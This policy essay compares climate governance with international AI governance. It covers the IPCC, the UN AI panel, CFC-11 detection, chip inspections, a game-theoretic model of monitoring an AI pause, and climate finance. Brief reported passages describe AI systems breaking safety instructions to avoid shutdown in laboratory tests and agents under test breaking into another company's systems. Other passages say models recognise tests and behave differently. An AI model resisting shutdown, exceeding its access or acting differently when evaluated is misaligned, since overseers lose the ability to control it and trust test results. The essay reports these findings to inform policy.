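Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, had warned that the reports would be ready for the stocktake only if governments chose a timetable by the end of 2026 (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). On 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Judging by the dates in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), even the fastest proposed schedule would deliver only one of the three reports before the technical phase of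 the stocktake ends in June 2028. The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, left in January 2026.

### Did the assessments change policy?

Negotiators have drawn on IPCC reports for every major UN climate agreement of the past three decades, and international courts have cited the reports. According to Reuters, the findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal. The sixth assessment was also a direct input to the first global stocktake.

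This shows that governments use the reports, but not that they would have acted differently without them. Small island states campaigned for the 1.5°C goal because their survival was at stake. Global emissions kept growing for decades after the first assessment in 1990.

A stronger case is the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, which found that holding warming to that level would mean cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to net zero around 2050. Britain wrote a 2050 net-zero target into law the following year, on the advice of a committee that had relied on the report, and the European Union, Japan and others soon chose the same date. The scientists had given legislators a date they could copy, but had much less success getting governments to cut emissions fast enough to meet it.

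The dispute over dates is indirect evidence that the reports have influence. Governments argued for nearly three years about when to publish them, which suggests they expected the reports to make a difference.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments backed an international report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The writers added two short updates later in 2025.

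More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026. They reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text.

The report already seems to have had some influence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which some experts noted that the report's risk categories appear in Chinese AI law. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report. This influence is modest, but the two countries that lead in AI will find it easier to compare incidents if they classify them the same way.

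### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership and a formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. They come from 37 countries, according to The National, and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

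The mandate excludes military AI. The panel therefore cannot assess one of the main prizes that states are racing for.

It wrote its *Preliminary Report* in three months and published it on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reached these main conclusions:

- AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. In one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.
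- Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
- A few companies in a few countries dominate development. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025.
- Companies and governments use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but rarely measure whether they work.
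- Some important questions remain open, including how AI will affect total employment and how much it raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

The panel's mandate requires it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The IPCC follows the same rule. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise its work on evidence. But the boundary is not sharp, as the panel called a UN-based platform for talks between AI companies, governments and scientists "one promising option", which comes close to recommending it.

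### The challenge to its independence

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown it was independent of industry or governments. The panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. But it did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests.

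The critics stress that they have no evidence of improper influence. Still, conflicts of interest are a real concern, since at least one member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. A public register of members' interests would cost little and let readers judge for themselves.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreements and of emphasizing catastrophic risks without explaining how it chose its topics. The first accusation is only partly fair. On jobs, for example, the panel reported both that employment of young Americans in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others and that Danish data show almost no effect. But it did not use anything like the IPCC's standard terms for confidence, so readers cannot tell which findings its members considered firm.

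In one respect, the panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC. Its members had full discretion over the content, and each promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Governments had argued over this independence when they designed the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a channel for governments to give the panel some guidance, and richer countries opposed having one.

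### The Geneva Dialogue

The panel presented its findings at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary. Two were that AI can help countries develop if they build the capacity to use it well, and that unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines who benefits. Speakers also often raised human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. These are the co-chairs' observations and do not bind any government.

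Governments and other participants came with different priorities. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. (The gap in capacity between countries is a subject in its own right.)

The United States took part only at working level. A senior adviser from the White House science office gave a speech about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Ministers from dozens of countries therefore discussed AI governance without a senior representative of the country that has most of the computing power. China places more importance on international AI bodies but is also building its own. According to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement in Shanghai later in July to establish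 a World AI Cooperation Organization.

The panel's first full annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Switzerland will host a separate AI summit in Geneva that year. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third Dialogue, although the panel's members serve until early 2029. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel will lose the forum for which it writes its annual reports.

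### Can a panel keep up with AI?

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. This is slow even for climate policy, but most of what scientists know about carbon dioxide changes little in that time. AI capabilities change much faster. The table shows how much the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow between reports if the trend cited by the UN panel continued.

| Time between reports | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
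|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Six years | About 1,250 times | About 260,000 times |

At the slower rate, AI would go from completing tasks that take a person an hour to completing tasks that take more than half a working year in the six years after an assessment. The trend may not last, and it covers only some kinds of software work. But an AI panel that followed the IPCC's schedule would be describing systems that nobody used any more.

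The UN panel's annual reports reduce this problem, and the panel can also issue short briefs between them. It released its first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after the public learned that AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel released an unedited version of the brief so that it would be out in time for the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders.

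Working this fast rules out line-by-line approval by governments, which provides the main political benefit of the IPCC's method. President Trump can call warnings about AI a hoax without contradicting anything American delegates have signed.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a way to keep some of both advantages. Working groups would report twice a year, and more often on urgent topics. A council of governments could review the annual report and add footnotes, which would let governments record their disagreements without blocking publication. Footnotes would make it harder for a government to raise new objections later, although they would not show that every government accepted the rest of the text.

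### Evidence inside companies

IPCC authors work mainly from published research, and anyone with the right instruments can collect much of the underlying evidence. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately, while the company stressed doubt in public. Its public statements misled many people, but university scientists could still measure the atmosphere themselves.

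An AI company has much more control over the evidence. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see how the company trained it, what went wrong in internal tests, or what its unreleased models can do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even accurate data may mislead.

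Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel relies on the kind of evidence it criticises, including benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. That estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, so it is not simply a company's claim about itself. But the objection applies to much of the other safety evidence, and the panel did not explain how it corrected for this.

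A panel that assesses published research cannot solve the problem alone, because it has no power to demand unpublished results. Some experts in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only regulators and evaluators. A panel could then use evaluators' conclusions without publishing trade secrets or instructions for misuse. But the panel would have to trust the evaluators, whereas a reader who doubts the IPCC can look up the studies it cites.

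### How much do experts agree?

AI experts do not agree about catastrophe in the way that climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. In September 2026 a former Anthropic employee said that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and several members of the UN panel criticised such language. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which is where experts still disagree.

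The panel included a finding only if it had broad support among its members. This rule protects the panel's credibility, but it could also keep a risk that a third of experts take very seriously out of the report. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range had a similar fault.

Comparing the science of AI with today's climate science is also unfair, because the IPCC took three decades to become as certain as it is now about the cause of warming.

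| Year of assessment | The IPCC's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the recent warming |
| 2007 | Very likely |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the main cause |
| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the climate |

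Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, when the IPCC had not yet attributed any warming to people. Disagreement among experts therefore need not prevent an international agreement, although the convention required little of its members.

Climate scientists in 1990 were already certain that more greenhouse gases would warm the planet, because the physics was well established. They were unsure mainly about how much and how soon. By contrast, AI researchers today have no accepted theory that links a given level of capability to a given chance of disaster. More data might help them agree on what current systems do without settling what much stronger ones would do.

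### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel describes the problem facing governments as an "evidence dilemma", a term the *International AI Safety Report* had already used. Governments need good evidence to make sound decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and one more year of research would show whether it is. Precautions during that year would cost $10 billion and prevent any disaster. If the system is dangerous and nobody takes precautions, it has a 20% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage before the research is finished.

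The expected cost of waiting is 10% × 20% × $1 trillion, or $20 billion, so the precautions are worth their price. If the chance of a disaster within the year were 1% instead of 20%, the expected cost would be $1 billion, and governments would do better to wait for the results. The dilemma is most serious when harm can occur before there is proof, as it might with AI if capabilities keep doubling within months.

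Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. The climate convention states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But it does not specify how much evidence is enough, and governments that wanted to wait delayed action.

Acting early can also go wrong. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and reversed the decision 18 days later. Tucker and colleagues cite this as an example of what happens when officials act on their own discretion instead of following a process set out in law. They think the panel makes such episodes more likely by dismissing existing regulation as inadequate for frontier AI.

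Governments could reduce both risks by agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which measures. On the day the panel released its first brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must remain under human control. It called on governments to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Such an institution would need to know when a model had crossed a threshold, and staff at the company that built the model would usually know first.

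## Checking compliance when a violation could be decisive

A government that limits its own companies needs to know whether other governments are doing the same. Environmental treaties rely mostly on countries to report their own emissions, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. AI has no equivalent test, and a violation might change the balance of power before anyone discovered it.

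### How countries and scientists count emissions

Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit national greenhouse gas inventories. Officials mostly calculate the figures rather than measure emissions directly. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as the tonnes of coal burned in a year, by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide released per tonne. This is fairly accurate for fossil fuels, because companies keep records of the fuel they buy and sell, but much less accurate for methane from leaking pipes or carbon from cleared forests.

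Scientists can compare these "bottom-up" estimates with "top-down" ones based on measurements of gases in the air. Satellites can spot large methane leaks at individual oil and gas sites. Carbon dioxide is harder to spot, because the air already contains so much that the plume from one power station barely stands out. The best evidence on industrial gases with no natural source comes from stations that sample the air in remote places. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one network of these stations, and an international group of scientists runs another.

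### The CFC-11 case

The Montreal Protocol's ban on making CFCs became worldwide in 2010. Old foam and appliances still leaked CFC-11, but scientists expected these emissions to shrink steadily.

Natural processes remove about 1.9% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.8% a year, according to Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues' *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021), so emissions must have been replacing the other 1.1%. From 2014 to 2018 the decline slowed to 0.5% a year, so emissions were replacing 1.4%, about a quarter more than before.

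Stephen Montzka's team at NOAA published a much more careful version of this calculation in 2018. The team estimated the increase at 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Countries were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the Northern Hemisphere.

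Remote stations measure the global average well but are bad for locating a source. To find where CFC-11 was coming from, researchers measured pulses of the gas at two stations downwind of China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and used weather models to work out where the air had come from. In May 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012 (Science News, *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*). All four of their models showed the largest changes in Shandong and Hebei, but the researchers could not pinpoint sources within a province (Caixin Global, 2019).

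Eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. There were too few stations to locate the rest, although a later analysis described by UNEP suggests that western and tropical Asia also contributed.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already found some of the users in 2018. They obtained evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were making foam with CFC-11, and traders told them that most of the industry used the chemical because it was cheaper and worked better. The Chinese government's own inspectors visited 1,172 companies and found only ten, all small, that had used CFC-11. They seized 29.9 tonnes of it, less than half a percent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China.

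In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) cite these inspections and argue that other scientists have overestimated illegal production. In their model, some of the increase comes from old foam, which releases more gas when buildings and appliances reach the end of their lives. But even their middle scenario includes 25,000 tonnes of unreported production a year.

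Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before 2013. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Old foam can't easily explain such a sudden fall, because foam already in walls keeps leaking regardless of enforcement.

China had announced new inspections and tougher enforcement after the discovery, and Montzka said the Montreal Protocol appeared to have passed a major test. But publicity may not fully explain this apparent success, because some producers may have been stopping before the world knew about them. Factories often make a related gas, CFC-12, alongside CFC-11, and Chipperfield and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-12 from eastern China fell suddenly around 2016. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for both, fell around 2017.

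The violation did little lasting damage. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that it will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. A gap in the treaty may do more harm than the violation. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. The real figure is about 3.6%, and these legal emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

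The next violation may be harder to find. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

### Why late detection was good enough

Five years passed between the first extra emissions and the public report. That delay was tolerable because the harm built up slowly and mostly stopped growing when the emissions stopped. Foam makers saved some money, but China gained no power that would have helped it resist pressure from other countries.

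The Chinese government could also enforce its own law against small companies without giving up anything it valued. Scientists didn't need anyone's permission to collect the evidence, because the wind carried it to South Korea and Japan.

Much of the warming from carbon dioxide, unlike that from CFC-11, will last for centuries. But a country that secretly exceeded its emissions target for five years would add only a small fraction to the world total, and other governments would still have time to demand larger cuts or impose a trade penalty.

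A secret AI project could be faster and harder to reverse. Suppose two states agree to pause, and one continues in a hidden data centre. Within a year it might have systems that can disable its rival's computer networks, improve its weapons and speed up its own research. A rival that discovered the violation only then might be unable to catch up or punish the violator. Nobody could count on the violating state's government to enforce the agreement, because the violator would be that government or a company under its protection.

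This danger depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into power. If armies and industries need years to adopt a new system, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view of AI suggests, the rival would have longer to respond. A cyberattack needs less preparation than a new generation of weapons, so the time to respond probably varies by use.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which need buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. These are the easiest things to check. Gan gives the example of a plan by the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and allow training runs only in audited facilities.

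Evaluators inside AI companies could supply some of the information. But Wagman points out that they address the problem within a company, not between rival states. China would have little reason to trust an evaluator chosen only by Americans.

Better training methods are much harder to detect than data centres. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the data centre would look the same from outside. A state could also steal or secretly copy a model's weights, then run or modify the model without repeating the original training.

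An example shows why the number of chips involved matters so much. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors take apart and test a random sample of new AI chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If a country tampers with n chips and inspectors sample a share p of all chips, the chance that they pick at least one of the altered ones is:

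1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each altered chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 63% when 1,000 chips are altered and over 99% when 5,000 are. When only one chip is altered, it is 0.1%. Training a powerful model in secret would require many altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to extract an existing model.

Inspections can also endanger the country that allows them. An inspector who checks a training run might learn the methods behind a country's lead, or find a weakness that hackers could exploit. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that would prove a state is complying can also make it less secure.

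### A model of the response window

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* tries to work out how much time and monitoring a country would need to respond to a violation. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop advancing their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research.

The first step is to find the *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if it secretly carried on. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In a simplified version with constant research speed, let u be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Then:

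catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so a leader with a six-month lead has about 12 months before the follower catches up. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months, because its progress would not slow as it ran out of things to copy.

The *response window* is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the leader can restart immediately, the window at the start of the pause is 12 months.

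The window then shrinks, even though neither country's AI has improved, because both keep installing chips to serve their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that cheats after 24 months therefore has 16 times as much computing power as it had at the start, and its own research goes four times as fast. It can catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the window is 8.61 months.

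Gan compares the rewards of complying and cheating. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country before it pays for monitoring.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a cheater takes a gamble. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. Let q be the chance of discovery within the window. Cheating is no better than complying when:

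1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5, or q ≥ 32%

Monitoring can therefore deter a cheater even if it would probably miss the violation. If m is the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce during a violation, and w is the window in months, then q = 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires:

m ≥ 0.383/w

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed, m. Each unit of m lowers a country's payoff by 27, and no country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race. That limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.0556, so the agreement works only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The window reaches that length at month 18.9.

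| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

At month 24 the countries could still deter each other, but neither would think it worth the price.

The monitoring cost includes only resources, not the risk of letting inspectors in. At the start of the pause, monitoring takes up 0.86 of the gain of 1.5, leaving 0.64. A country would refuse to join if inspections also harmed its security by more than that.

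### How far to trust the dates

The end date changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
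| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Never starts |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because the game no longer applies by then. The time left in the 36-month pause is shorter than the follower would need to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before losing its lead.

Matched safety research makes the pause safer. Gan assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause, and a separate simulation suggests that matched research could cut the risk by about a third, to 6.8%. This makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

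These dates are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and chose the values for the growth of computing power, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The values placed on survival and strategic control were not based on evidence. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a violation by the leader. If that response time shrinks as the leader's computing power grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

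The payoffs rest on a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's simulation of the same scenario puts that risk at 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Cooperation would become possible at month 6.1, after safety research had made a race less deadly, and would end at month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, a pause is worth so much less that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. The main result of nearly 19 months therefore depends on an intermediate level of risk.

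In the model, any overtaking also counts as decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited the full 36 months would pull ahead, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it before then.

The conclusion that growing computing power shortens the window is more robust than the dates, because it assumes only that more chips make secret research faster. It also suggests a remedy that Gan does not test, which is for the agreement to limit the total number of chips as well as their use. In the model, the window would then stay at 12 months. Chips are among the easiest things to count, but companies would have to give up the revenue from serving more customers, and better research methods could still shorten the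 window.

### Reasons to think checks could work

If only two countries are essential to a pause, each can focus its intelligence agencies on the other. A secret project would have to hide its chips, electricity supply and staff, and one informant could expose it.

Deterring violations may require less reliable monitoring than many people expect. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes. A government willing to accept worse odds might still cheat, and at that level of monitoring it would succeed 68% of the time. Discovering 90% of violations in time would require six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That would cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains, so cautious governments need cheaper monitoring as well as more of it.

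Technology built into AI chips might provide a way to check compliance. Aarne and Petrie describe a small extra processor, housed in a tamper-resistant case, that could prove what an AI chip had been doing or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. The device could in principle confirm that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing the model.

Rivals would worry that the device's designer had left a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make one of two processors that perform the same check, and the device would lock itself if their results differed. Each bloc could also build the protective case for the other's chips, since it would want that case to be hard to open.

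Nuclear arms control offers a simpler version of the same idea. Under the 1991 START treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. An American government assessment of START, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The last is easy to neglect when debating inspections. In Gan's example, a country that needs one month to restart its AI programme loses four months of possible cooperation compared with one that can restart at once.

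Aarne and Petrie think governments could expand a basic version of chip-based checks fairly quickly, but would need longer to reach a very high level of assurance. Chips without the device would remain in use, so countries would have to register them and watch for secret stockpiles. Some chips would go undetected, and they expect the system to work mainly for the most powerful models, whose developers need too many chips to hide easily, at least until training methods improve.

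## Sharing costs and benefits between countries

Governments that can check one another's conduct may still fail to agree if some think the deal is unfair. Poorer countries have argued since before the first climate treaty that the countries that caused the problem should bear most of the cost. Many of the same governments now worry that they will face the risks of AI without sharing in its benefits.

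### Common but differentiated responsibilities

In 1990 the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, the average person in China about two, and the average Indian about 0.7. If every country had cut its emissions by a fifth, Americans would still have emitted 16 tonnes each, while Indians, many of whom had no electricity, would have emitted less than 0.6. Countries that industrialised late therefore refused equal limits. They argued that rich countries had produced most of the extra carbon dioxide in the air and could best afford to stop emitting it.

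Rich countries replied that many of their emissions came before governments understood the danger, and that their own cuts would achieve little if emissions in Asia grew without limit. The first reply is weak, because a country that grew rich by burning coal still has the money, whatever its leaders knew at the time. The second is sound, but it is a better argument for helping poorer countries develop with lower emissions than for giving every country the same limit.

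In the 1992 climate convention, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and sorted countries into lists. The industrialised countries in Annex I, including Russia and other former communist states, were to lead in cutting emissions. The richer members of that group were also in Annex II and had to help pay developing countries' costs. All other countries had only general duties, such as reporting their emissions, and the convention recognised that ending poverty came first for them.

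The lists barely changed as the world economy changed. Singapore and Qatar were still classed as developing countries after they became richer than most Annex II countries. So was China, which by 2007 was the world's largest emitter. The Kyoto Protocol's limits followed much the same division.

The Paris Agreement has no such lists, and responsibilities now depend on "different national circumstances", which can change. Developed countries must still provide finance, while others are only encouraged to. In the final hours of the negotiations, the Americans found that the draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. The French hosts changed the word to "should", since a binding duty might have required the US Senate's approval. Letting each country choose its own share ended much of the argument over limits, but countries continued to argue over money.

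### The $100 billion promise

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, rich countries offered to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The offer won over many governments that had been wary of a new agreement, according to Brookings' *COP28 and the ghosts of Copenhagen* (2023). But the donors never agreed how much each would pay or exactly what would count toward the total.

Developed countries missed the deadline for their $100 billion climate finance commitment. The total was still $89.6 billion in 2021, according to *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. It passed $100 billion in 2022. The later figures come from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

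| Year | Total | Amount for low-income countries | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $11.1 billion | 10% |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $8.4 billion | 6% |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $9.6 billion | 7% |

These totals make donors look more generous than they were, because they count loans at full value, although borrowers must repay them, and ignore inflation. Adjusted for US consumer prices, $100 billion in 2009 was worth about $146 billion in 2024, so donors had still not delivered the original value of their promise. According to the OECD, only a quarter of the money in 2024 went to adaptation, such as flood defences, which the poorest countries need most. eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* reports that growth that year came from private investors, while public finance fell by 2.6%.

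In 2024 rich countries promised developing countries $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, but the final agreement kept that figure only as a wider target for money from all sources, including private investors. The $300 billion goal is not adjusted for inflation, and the first official review of progress is due in 2028.

Small island states also wanted help with harm they could no longer prevent, such as homes lost to the sea. Rich countries resisted for years because they feared that paying would mean admitting legal liability, but they agreed to a loss and damage fund in 2022. Four years later they had pledged $822 million, but the fund had paid out nothing, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). According to the fund's announcement (FRLD 2026), 119 countries requested about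 $2.8 billion in its first round, eight times the $342 million the board had made available. The board postponed its first regular awards until December 2026.

After floods struck Nepal in August 2026, the fund's board set aside $20 million in October, but it needed a special request and an extraordinary meeting to do so. Carbon Brief calculated that this would cover 0.7% of the cost of the floods. A co-chair told AFP that the fund was not an emergency service. A fund that compensates countries for AI accidents would have to pay faster, because a poor country would need money within days of a cyberattack on its hospitals.

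The late payments damaged trust. During the 2023 conference, Brookings reported that many developing countries were questioning the value of staying engaged. In Antalya in 2026, governments left a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation undecided. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) lists finance and equity among the conference's growing divisions. But weak terms on finance did not cause the Antalya pact to fail, as Chatterjee and Kung, who are critical of rich countries, acknowledge. The United States, the only big country to have left the Paris Agreement, was supposed to be a donor.

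Broken promises seem to have made new promises less useful in bargaining, without driving the recipients away. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund avoided much of this trouble because it paid for specific things, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. A promise to share the benefits of AI would be easier to keep and harder to evade if negotiators settled who owes what, and by when.

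### Who controls the computing power

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and China has about 15%. All other countries, where nearly four-fifths of people live, have the remaining 10%. Per person, the United States has roughly 20 times as much as China and 140 times as much as the rest of the world.

The gap in use is smaller because American data centres serve customers abroad, but those customers depend on decisions made in Washington. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many US partners sought assurances that they would keep access to American models, according to the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says such countries face an awkward choice between closed American systems and downloadable Chinese models. It adds that countries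 without their own chips and models have little influence over the standards that will apply to them.

This dependence helps to explain why, before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked building capacity above safety, unlike most other groups. Developing countries made a similar choice in 1992, when they put economic growth ahead of emission cuts. Governments may still consider safety important. Some kinds of capacity are also safety measures, because a country with no computing power or trained evaluators cannot test the models its hospitals use. CADE reports that speakers in Geneva wanted developing countries to be able to shape and govern AI as well as use it.

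### Would a freeze be fair to China?

An agreement to stop advancing AI would apply the same rule to the United States and China but preserve the American lead. Limits on computing power raise the same difficulty. The table uses today's shares as units.

| Rule | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at today's level | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| Both cut by half | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 to 1 |
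| China may grow to half the American level | 75 | 37.5 | 2 to 1 |
| Both accept China's present level as the limit | 15 | 15 | None |

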